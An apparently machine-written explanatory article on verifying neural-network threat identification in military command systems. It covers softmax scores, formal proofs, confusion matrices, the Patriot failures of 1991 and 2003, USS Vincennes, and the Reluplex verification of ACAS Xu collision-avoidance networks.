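# Verifying neural-network threat identification in military command systems: what proofs, audits and independent tests can establish

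## Threat identification in command systems and what verifying it means

A military command system consists of software and the people who use it to turn sensor data into a picture of the battlefield and then decide whether to engage or hold fire. Threat identification is the part of that work that assigns a detected object to a class, such as hostile missile, friendly aircraft or civilian vehicle. Operators long did this with written rules and their own eyes. Increasingly, some of it is done by a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions a programmer wrote. US forces have adopted one such product, the Maven Smart System, at command headquarters around the world, according to CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown University study.

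A wrong label at this step can kill the wrong people or let a missile through, so whoever fields such a network needs some reason to trust its output before first using it. Engineers have established methods for gaining that kind of trust in ordinary software. How far those methods apply to a trained network depends on where the network sits in the command system, what it computes, and exactly what people claim about it.

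### From sensor return to engagement decision

Air defence at sea illustrates the full path from detection to firing. Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, divides a warship's combat system into three groups of components: "detect" components find and track objects, "control" components identify them and decide whether to engage, and "engage" components schedule and carry out the firing.

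A single echo on the ship's radar gives little more than a position at one moment. The system links it with later echoes and with measurements from other ships and aircraft, and filters them into a track. A track should correspond to one physical object, and it holds everything the system has on that object: position and velocity, class (aircraft, cruise missile, ballistic missile, clutter, debris), type within the class, and, where it applies, identity as friend or foe. When objects fly close together or turn sharply, the software may mix measurements from two of them during linking, and a correct label can then end up on the wrong track.

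The next step is to identify the object. Bath's example is deciding whether a track belongs to a threat, which the ship should engage, or to an airliner or a piece of debris, which it should not. In the combat systems Bath describes, written rules, which the navy calls doctrine, define what further evidence the system needs before it can identify a track. The US armed forces' joint doctrine on air and missile threats, *JP 3-01*, describes a similar device, the ID matrix, a logic tree that sorts tracks into friendly, hostile, unknown or neutral. The evidence may be a reply from a transponder, the place the object took off from, a visual sighting, or whether an aircraft keeps to its assigned route and height. Some weapon systems can identify tracks automatically. This saves time in a crowded sky, but according to *JP 3-01* it can also lead to fire on friendly forces or civilians and accidental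 protection for the enemy.

A neural network in a command system usually supplies evidence by assigning a class to a picture or a radar signature. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field for synthetic-aperture radar (radar that builds up an image as its carrier moves), divides the task into detection, which locates possible targets in a large image, and classification, which names the category of each. A network may do either or both. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports that many militaries and companies also see machine learning as the way to turn sensor data into predictions and proposed courses of action.

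*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, includes a scenario that shows what reaches the operator. A submarine scans the horizon with its optronic mast, a camera mast that serves as a periscope. A detection network finds three vessels and crops their images, and a separate classification network gives each a label and a confidence score. The officer's screen shows a box around each vessel with its distance, label and score. Two are civilian. For the third, a warning appears because the military and civilian scores are too close. The officer opens a view that marks the parts of the image behind each score, zooms in on the bow and recognises a whaling harpoon. The submarine dives to avoid a collision. To show that the scenario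 is technically realistic, the white paper describes a classifier trained on pictures from a commercial warship database and its output for a photograph of a whaling ship. The classifier gave 28% to "training ship", a fairly civilian class, and 20% to "patrol boat", a military one. Both labels were wrong, and the officer in the scenario identified the ship only by inspecting the image. HENSOLDT sells such equipment, and the photograph was chosen to illustrate the point, so the example shows how a display can work but does not establish how often it will.

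The decision to engage is separate from identification and comes after it. *JP 3-01* defines combat identification as characterising an object accurately enough to support an engagement decision, and it leaves the commander to weigh confidence in the identification against the risk of getting it wrong. Under a massed attack, a commander may accept weaker evidence and more danger to friendly aircraft so that no missile gets through. Authority to engage is also distinct from authority to identify. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), American strategy documents keep responsibility for decisions with military leaders and authorised personnel. The same label with the same score can therefore lead to a launch on one day and a further check on another, and the network's error rate is not the same as the error rate of the whole system.

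### How a network arrives at a label

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, describes the standard network as a stack of layers. Each node in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer does the same to the results, using its own weights.

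The last layer produces one number per class. A final function, softmax, turns these into positive scores that add up to 1 by raising the constant e to the power of each number and dividing each result by their total. If the last layer yields 2.0 for launcher, 1.0 for lorry and 0.1 for bus, the scores are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the operator's screen shows the label "launcher" with 66%. Because the scores always add up to 1 across the listed classes, a classifier of this design cannot assign any share to "none of these". If it were given an image of a whaling ship, it would still divide 100% among launcher, lorry and bus. The 66% is also not a measured chance of being right unless somebody has checked how often labels with that score are correct.

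Developers choose the number and size of a neural network's layers and collect examples labelled with the right answer, but a training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them in small steps to reduce the network's errors. The rule that separates a launcher from a lorry exists only in those weights. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that a computer-vision model can have up to hundreds of millions of such parameters, and that they generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem.

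Bollig has a pair of toy networks that make this concrete. Both take two numbers, pass them through three ReLU nodes and add up the results with weights. Network A has weights of 1, −1 and 0, and it computes

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the formula shows that the network returns x₂ plus any amount by which x₁ exceeds it, which is the larger of the two inputs. Network B has the same structure, but its weights are less tidy numbers such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, as they often are after training. For the inputs 3 and 2 it returns 3.049; for 4 and 9, 9.026; and for 4 and 93, 92.79. All three results are within 2% of the larger input, but none of these tests used two negative numbers. For −5 and −3, the network returns 0.07 instead of −3, because all three sums are negative, ReLU sets them to zero, and only the final bias is left.

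### How engineers verify ordinary code

Picking the top score is itself a job for ordinary code, and three lines are enough for it:

```
best = score[0]
for k = 1 to n-1:
    if score[k] > best: best = score[k]
```

The goal is to prove that `best` is the largest of the n scores when the loop ends. This is the specification, the precise statement of what the program must do. Testing examples can't prove it, because there are infinitely many possible lists of scores. Engineers instead look for an invariant, a property that holds in every state the program can reach at a given point. Here the invariant is that `best` equals the largest of the first k scores once the program has processed them.

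Before the loop starts, the program has dealt with only one entry, and `best` equals it. If the invariant holds up to entry k − 1, it also holds up to entry k, because the program copies entry k into `best` if it is larger and otherwise leaves `best` as it was, which is already right. When the loop stops after entry n − 1, the invariant is the specification. This is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. Here the proof assumes that the list has at least one score and that every score is a proper number. Computers also have a special value for failed calculations, "not a number", for which every comparison comes out false. If that value is first in the list, the loop will return it.

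Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification fits the real task. The loop passes verification. But the officer in the submarine scenario needed a warning when the top two scores were close, so a program that reports only the largest score would fail validation even though the proof that it meets its specification is correct.

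For large programs, a tool called a verifier finds or checks the proof. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. A tool that answered "don't know" to everything would be sound but useless, so people who build verifiers care about completeness as well as soundness.

### What is missing in a network

In the loop, everyone who reads the code can agree that the variable `best` means "the largest score so far", and the invariant relies on that meaning. Network A's first node also has a clear meaning, since it holds the amount by which one input exceeds the other. The three intermediate values in network B have no clear meaning of their own and only serve to compute a fourth. A vision network has a great many intermediate values, and nobody can write next to one of its nodes what ought to be true at that point. The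 usual proof goes step by step through the program from one meaningful state to the next, so it has no intermediate states to work with here.

The heat maps on the submarine officer's screen estimate which parts of a single picture raised a particular score. The method HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB chose to produce them works without access to the network's internals. The heat maps may help an officer, but they do not establish what a node must contain for all pictures.

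Properties of a network's inputs and outputs can still be proved. Every weight in network B's final layer is positive, and ReLU never yields a negative number, so the output can never fall below the final bias of 0.07. This proof covers every possible pair of inputs and does not depend on what the nodes mean. It also shows that network B does not compute the maximum. Bollig lists similar properties that people want from real networks. One is that a small network gives the same labels as a large one throughout a given set of inputs, so it can safely replace the large one. Another is local robustness, which means that the label for a given image, whatever it is, stays the same for every image within a small, defined distance, measured for example by the total change in pixel values. Nobody has been able to state in this form what makes an image a picture of a launcher.

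Bollig shows that, for networks built from weighted sums and ReLU, such input-output questions can be translated into a branch of logic for which an algorithm always finds the answer. A sound and complete verifier is therefore possible in principle. However, the translation creates two cases for each ReLU node, depending on whether its sum is positive, so 300 nodes give up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to rule out. For this reason, Bollig calls scalability an essential criterion for any method.

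### Counting wrong labels

Without a definition of "launcher", one can still show the network vehicles whose class is known and count. The result is a confusion matrix. The figures here are invented, for a test with 100 pictures of each vehicle:

| The vehicle is a | Label: launcher | Label: lorry | Label: bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| launcher | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| lorry | 6 | 88 | 6 |
| bus | 2 | 10 | 88 |

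The diagonal holds the correct labels, 266 out of 300, for an accuracy of 89%. For the class "launcher", a false positive is another type of vehicle labelled "launcher", and there are 8 (6 lorries and 2 buses). A false negative is a launcher labelled as something else, and there are 10. Precision is the share of "launcher" labels that are correct, 90 out of 98, or 92%. Recall is the share of launchers that the network labelled correctly, 90 out of 100, or 90%.

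The errors in these cells differ in their consequences. A bus labelled "lorry" may not matter if nobody intends to fire at lorries, but a launcher labelled "lorry" may survive to fire, and a bus labelled "launcher" may lead to a strike on its passengers. If two cells were swapped, so that 10 buses were labelled as launchers and 2 as lorries, accuracy would still be 89%, but the network would be five times as dangerous to people on buses. The Department of Defense illustrates the general point with a model that always predicts that no terrorist attack is coming, which is almost perfectly accurate and of no use. The department also warns against single scores that weigh precision and recall equally, because commanders do not weigh them equally in most real missions. Developers cannot reduce both kinds of error just by moving a threshold. If the system shows "launcher" at a lower score, it will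 miss fewer launchers but mislabel more buses.

The choice of classes determines which errors a test can reveal. The *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged cars, buses, tanks and trucks into one "vehicle" class to evaluate models trained on civilian pictures. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model detects vehicles, but it hides confusion between vehicle types. With the same merger, the score on the 300 pictures above would be 300 out of 300, because the two buses would count as correct.

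### Proof, audit and test

Before a network is used, evidence about it can come from three sources, each suited to a different question.

A proof shows that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. It requires the network's weights, a specification, and a verifier that works on networks of that size.

A code audit examines what the supplier actually built, and from what. Independent inspectors read the source code and, where they have access, examine the weights, the training data and the build process. Their access ranges from black-box, where they can only send in inputs and look at the labels, to white-box, where they can also examine the weights and internals. In a rule-based system, an auditor can find the line that treats every fast, descending track as hostile, and object to it. In a network, the equivalent of that line is spread over the weights, so auditors rely more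 on other evidence of how the network was built. The Department of Defense, for example, wants developers to give its testers a clear account of the measures they trained for and how they divided their data between training and testing.

Independent testing measures how often the network fails and under what conditions. Testers run it on examples that its developers did not use in training and record the results in the confusion matrix. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, they look for failures as an opponent would. They cannot try every possible input, because even a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take about 10²⁴⁶⁶ forms, and a real sensor image is far larger. The Department of Defense considers traditional comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. It recommends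 formal methods as a complement to physical tests.

A test result is also specific to the conditions of the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it receives in use. Snow, a new camera, or an enemy who starts parking launchers under tarpaulins can cause it. The Department of Defense calls the resulting loss of performance "drift" and advises continual monitoring after fielding. Retraining is one remedy, but it produces new weights, and any earlier proofs, inspections and measurements apply only to the old ones.

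## The Patriot missile system: misidentification under written rules

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. In the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, it identified targets using rules that people had written and programmed, without a neural network. In 1991 a battery failed to engage an incoming ballistic missile, and in 2003 Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. Investigators could read the rules afterwards, so the two failures show fairly precisely which faults verification can catch in such a system.

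### Dhahran, 1991: a clock that lost time

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud, a short-range ballistic missile, hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer converted clock ticks into seconds.

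Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will be when the radar next looks for it. The computer then processes only the returns from a small zone around that point, called the range gate. The system confirms an object inside the gate as a Scud and filters out everything else. The gate is therefore a step in threat identification, and the system will not confirm a real Scud that falls outside it.

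The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by one tenth, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100…, and the pattern repeats forever. The registers that held numbers for the computer's arithmetic had 24 bits, so the computer dropped the digits that didn't fit.

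GAO does not print the stored value, but its figures match a fraction cut off after 23 binary places. At that precision a register can hold only multiples of 1/8,388,608. One tenth equals 838,860.8 of these units, and the computer kept 838,860. The missing 0.8 of a unit is about 0.000000095 seconds. The computer lost that much on every tick, and an hour has 36,000 ticks. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the loss came to 0.3433 seconds. GAO gives these values:

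| Running time | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 hours | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 hours | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 hours | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 hours | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

The distances correspond to a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. GAO's text gives a Scud's speed as roughly 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last shift about 575 metres, still far too much for Patriot to track the missile. Army officials said that Patriot would not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. Israeli recordings showed a 20% shift after 8 hours, so Patriot would reach that limit after about 20 hours. These figures imply a gate about 275 metres deep. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its gate had shifted by two and a half times its depth.

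The Army had most of this information two weeks earlier. The Israeli recordings reached the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, on 11 February. American commanders had no such recordings because they feared that plugging in a data recorder might shut the system down. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for 8 hours at a stretch, and did not work out when the error would become disabling. They released a correction on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching a battery off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

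### What an audit or a proof would have found

GAO's investigators audited the code themselves instead of relying on the Army's explanation. They read the assembly-language programs for tracking and engagement, identified the machine instructions that caused the error, and repeated the key calculations to check the correction. They did this after the deaths, but everything they used could have been available to an auditor before the war.

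A proof would have needed a timing specification, such as a requirement that the computed time stay less than 0.0687 seconds behind the true time for every running time up to T hours. The invariant is easy to find. After n ticks, the computed time is behind by n × 0.8/2²³ seconds. This holds at n = 0, and each tick adds the same error. The error reaches the limit after about 720,000 ticks, or 20 hours, so a sound verifier could certify the program for T = 8 but not for T = 100.

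However, somebody has to choose T. The Army had designed Patriot for Europe, to shoot at Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles from one site for a few hours and then move on. An engineer who relied on that plan might have set T at 10 and produced a correct proof that did not cover how Patriot was used in Saudi Arabia. Verification can find the loss of precision, but only validation can establish that batteries there would run for four days without a break.

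Ordinary testing could easily have missed the problem too, because a one-hour trial moves the gate by only 7 metres, which nobody would notice. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to look for other effects of long running times.

### Iraq, 2003: the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. The symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, coming directly at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired a missile that killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

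The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met all the criteria as it began its descent. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

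The board named seven other contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no cockpit warning, and a reply from it would have prevented the classification. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The broad criteria were one cause among several, but they made an IFF reply almost the only way to distinguish a friendly jet from a target.

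The board's published findings do not point to a coding error. A proof that the program labels a track "anti-radiation missile" exactly when the track meets the criteria would probably have succeeded, and it would have covered the Tornado's track. On this point Patriot failed validation rather than verification, because the program met its specification but the specification did not suit the actual air traffic over Kuwait.

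Formal methods could still have helped if they had been used to compare Patriot's missile criteria with the procedures for returning aircraft. Both describe a flight path in measurable quantities, so a verifier could have checked whether any path that obeys the procedures also meets the criteria when the transponder is silent. It would have found a path much like that of the Tornado, which was following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. But someone had to think of making the comparison, and the board found that planners had not taken the Patriot positions into account when they wrote the return procedures.

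### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance over the whole campaign. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and the board counted eight certain successes and one probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

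The board estimated that about 60 Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur. If the units made two million observations in the month and one in a million led to a false hostile label, the expected number of such labels would be two. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board thought this design was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

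In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system holds fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode's logic to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, was told by one of the contractor's engineers that they had adapted the logic from that system. Patriot works much lower down, where there is far more traffic and ambiguity. Hawley calls its logic "brittle", meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

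The Army first told units not to use automatic mode. In 1991, however, Scuds arrived too fast for operators to work through each step by hand, so crews switched it on. Hawley, who warned in a 1992 paper against relying on the mode, says its apparent success made the Army complacent. Operational tests after the 1991 war produced some of the same kinds of incident as the later shootdowns, but the Army did not act on them. The Defense Science Board describes a similar problem with the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed poorly in many training exercises. Testing had therefore exposed at least two of the weaknesses before the invasion, but this did not ensure that they were repaired.

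### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. While this arrangement was in place, a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. The Register (2004) reported that he was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

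In Hawley's account, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But his batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor, a new type with its own seeker, searched for a ballistic missile near the predicted point and found White's aircraft instead.

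The Defense Science Board describes the same incident more simply, saying that Patriot classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. If Hawley is right, the system treated interference as an object, and the crews were relying on launcher status to prevent firing in a mode where "ready" amounted to "fire". The Tornado, by contrast, had fit an overly broad description of a missile. The evidence for overly broad criteria is strong for the Tornado but thin for the F/A-18. In both cases, the system's design did not match how people were using it, and a proof that the code met its design would not have revealed that.

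### Automation bias, and the case of USS Vincennes

Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. People with this bias stop monitoring a system properly or accept its output without question. Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory partly blamed automation bias for the Patriot shootdowns in 2003. The team avoided putting too much of the blame on the crews, because they had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that drilled crews in fixed routines at the expense of critical thinking. *Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article on military accidents, traces the shootdowns further back, to how the military buys and develops software.

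The Tornado case fits the definition fairly well. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the RAF board believed that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. But the crew did make the one check available to them, the IFF query, and the lack of a reply was consistent with the label. A more sceptical crew would have had little other evidence to consider.

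The F/A-18 case is less clear. Keeping the launchers on standby was a sign of distrust, and the person who gave the fatal order had misunderstood or forgotten what the automatic mode would do. The term hardly applies to Dhahran, because the system gave the crew no false label to believe.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar but left the crew to identify them. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's data tapes show that the airliner climbed continuously until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. In the last minute or so, an operator repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship, although his console readout would have shown it climbing.

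By then the crew had identified the aircraft as an Iranian F-14 fighter, partly because of a single military IFF signal that may have come from another aircraft on the ground. The ship was also fighting gunboats. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who already expects an attack rejects data that do not fit. The officer advising the captain passed on the reports without looking at his own readout, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

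If the inquiry was right, this is close to the opposite of automation bias, because the crew believed each other over a computer that had the correct information. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation. It states that the captain asked about the aircraft by a track number that the computer had since reassigned to a US Navy jet, and that the reply, "descending", was true of the jet. On this account, the software was partly at fault for reusing a number while people were still using it. This does not explain everything, because the inquiry describes an operator who kept volunteering his reports over the ship's internal circuit. Under either explanation, a more accurate radar would not have prevented the shootdown.

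### Changing a written rule

After each of these failures, investigators could point to specific instructions or criteria. At Dhahran, they identified a handful of machine instructions. After the Vincennes shootdown, General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, faulted a written directive that counted "all" tracks originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and he committed to having it corrected. In the Tornado's case, investigators pointed to the criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The RAF board's published summary does not record whether the US Army later narrowed those criteria. The Army did add a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from engaging a track without an operator's explicit consent.

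Narrowing a written criterion also has predictable effects. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule labels a track a missile if it is faster than 400 knots, descending, and silent on IFF, and that an engineer raises the speed to 600 knots. Every track that meets the new rule also met the old one, so the change cannot create new false alarms. It may make the system miss some real missiles, but only those flying between 400 and 600 knots, and the engineer can check whether the enemy has missiles that fly at those speeds.

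Suppose a trained network had given the Tornado the same wrong label. There would be no written criterion to narrow, so the obvious repair would be to add descending friendly aircraft to the training data and retrain. The new network might label this Tornado correctly, but retraining can shift the boundary between the classes anywhere, so the network might also mislabel tracks that the old one got right.

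Alternatively, engineers can leave the network unchanged and add a runtime monitor, a simpler component that they verify separately and that can block the network's output. For instance, the monitor might block the missile label for any track on the published return route. This brings back a written rule that people can read, prove things about and correct. The monitor protects only against mistakes that somebody has foreseen, and an enemy who learned the route could send a missile along it.

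The nearest equivalent to reading the criterion would be a proof that the network never outputs "missile" for any track within stated limits of speed, height and heading. Engineers can write such a statement when these three quantities are the network's inputs, but not when its input is a camera image.

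## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a small aircraft-collision network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In an experimental version, neural networks use the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft to choose one of five turn advisories. They do not identify threats, but like a network that labels radar tracks, they take a few measured quantities and return one answer from a fixed list. Because every input is a quantity with a unit, engineers can specify an advisory that the network must never give within a precise range of inputs, and a verifier can try to prove that it never does.

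*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved some properties of 45 of these networks and refuted others. Scopus lists 1,327 publications that cite the paper, and verifier developers still used the same networks as a standard test in 2026.

### A table of answers, compressed

Large airliners must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers work out the best advisory in advance. They treat an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem with uncertain information and look for rules that make collisions rarer without raising needless alarms. For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, this produced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that certified aircraft computers would not have enough memory for it. The developers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

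Seven quantities describe an encounter, and two of them determine which network runs. These are the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which the developers reduced to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. That makes 5 × 9 = 45 networks. The other five quantities are the inputs to each network:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, in feet
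- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own, the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict (keep going), weak left and weak right (turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turn at 3 degrees per second). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes in six hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters, far fewer than a large computer-vision model.

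Before the networks existed, certification work on ACAS Xu included 1.5 million simulated encounters. A table has a finite number of entries, so someone could in principle check them all. A network also gives advisories for inputs between those entries, and Katz and colleagues argue that no number of simulations can rule out a wrong advisory for those inputs.

### Two properties in words and symbols

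Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is close, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In that situation the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, for every input with

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five:

y_COC > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

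The angle limits keep the intruder within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, on a heading almost exactly opposite to the aircraft's own.

Property 1 covers the harmless end of the range, where the intruder is more than 17 kilometres away and much slower. For every input with

ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60,

the score for "clear of conflict" stays low: y_COC ≤ 1,500.

Both properties cover infinitely many inputs and include a judgement about what the network ought to do. Local robustness includes no such judgement, since a wrong answer can also be locally robust.

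### Why the proof is hard

A network with one input and two nodes is enough to show the difficulty. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

and try to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The method that takes the least computation is to work out the range of each node and add the ranges. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because the calculation does not account for both nodes depending on the same x, which prevents them from both being large at once.

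Splitting the problem by the sign of x restores that fact. If x is zero or positive, the second node is 0 and y equals x, so y is at most 1. If x is zero or negative, the first node is 0 and y equals −x, which is again at most 1. The two cases cover every x, so the property holds.

Each ReLU node is either active (its input sum is positive) or inactive (the sum is negative). Once the state of every node is fixed, the network is a linear formula and the proof is easy. But the 300 nodes of an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

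There is probably no general way round this, because Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input within given linear limits whose output falls within other given linear limits. One half of this result is simple, because anyone can quickly check a proposed input by running the network on it.

For the other half, they translated a famously hard puzzle called 3-SAT into a neural network. The puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of values makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

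1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all are false. The network represents "not c" as 1 − c. A final node adds up the clause results, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when that sum can equal the number of clauses. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm does. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how long a proof takes for a particular trained network.

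### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex looks for a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the property. Finding one shows that the property is false, and establishing that none exists proves it.

Reluplex extends simplex, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts with values that satisfy the equations but may lie outside their permitted limits. It then moves one value at a time back within its limits, adjusting others to keep the equations true, until all the values are within their limits or it is clear that no solution exists. A ReLU is not linear, so Reluplex represents each node by two variables, b for the weighted sum that goes in and f for the value that comes out. It allows f to differ from max(0, b) at first and corrects these mismatches as the search proceeds.

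The paper's own example uses the two-node network from above. (It describes the output as identical to the input, which is true only when x is not negative.) The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The search runs as follows:

1. All values start at 0. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two nodes' f values, so the first node's f must also rise to 0.5.
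3. That node's b is still 0, which would give an f of 0. Reluplex repairs the mismatch by raising b to 0.5.
4. Since b equals x in this node, x becomes 0.5.
5. In the second node b equals −x, so it becomes −0.5. Its f is 0, as it should be, and everything fits.

The answer is x = 0.5, and the search found it without treating any node's active and inactive cases separately. Reluplex splits a node into those two cases only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the limits on every variable as it searches, which often shows that a node is always active or always inactive for the inputs under study. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the nodes was often enough to settle the others.

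Reluplex did much better than general-purpose solvers. Katz and colleagues gave five of those solvers eight simple verification problems involving two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Two solvers solved none, two solved two, and one solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one. Earlier verifiers designed for neural networks had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

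### What Reluplex proved and refuted

The ten properties apply to different numbers of networks, which makes 171 separate questions. The times are totals for the questions that Reluplex answered.

| Property | Requirement | Proved | Refuted | No answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, slow intruder: score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 h |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 h |
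| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 h |
| 4 | Intruder ahead and slower, flying the same way: never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 h |
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | One correct advisory throughout a given region | 4 | 0 | 0 | 89 h |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 h |

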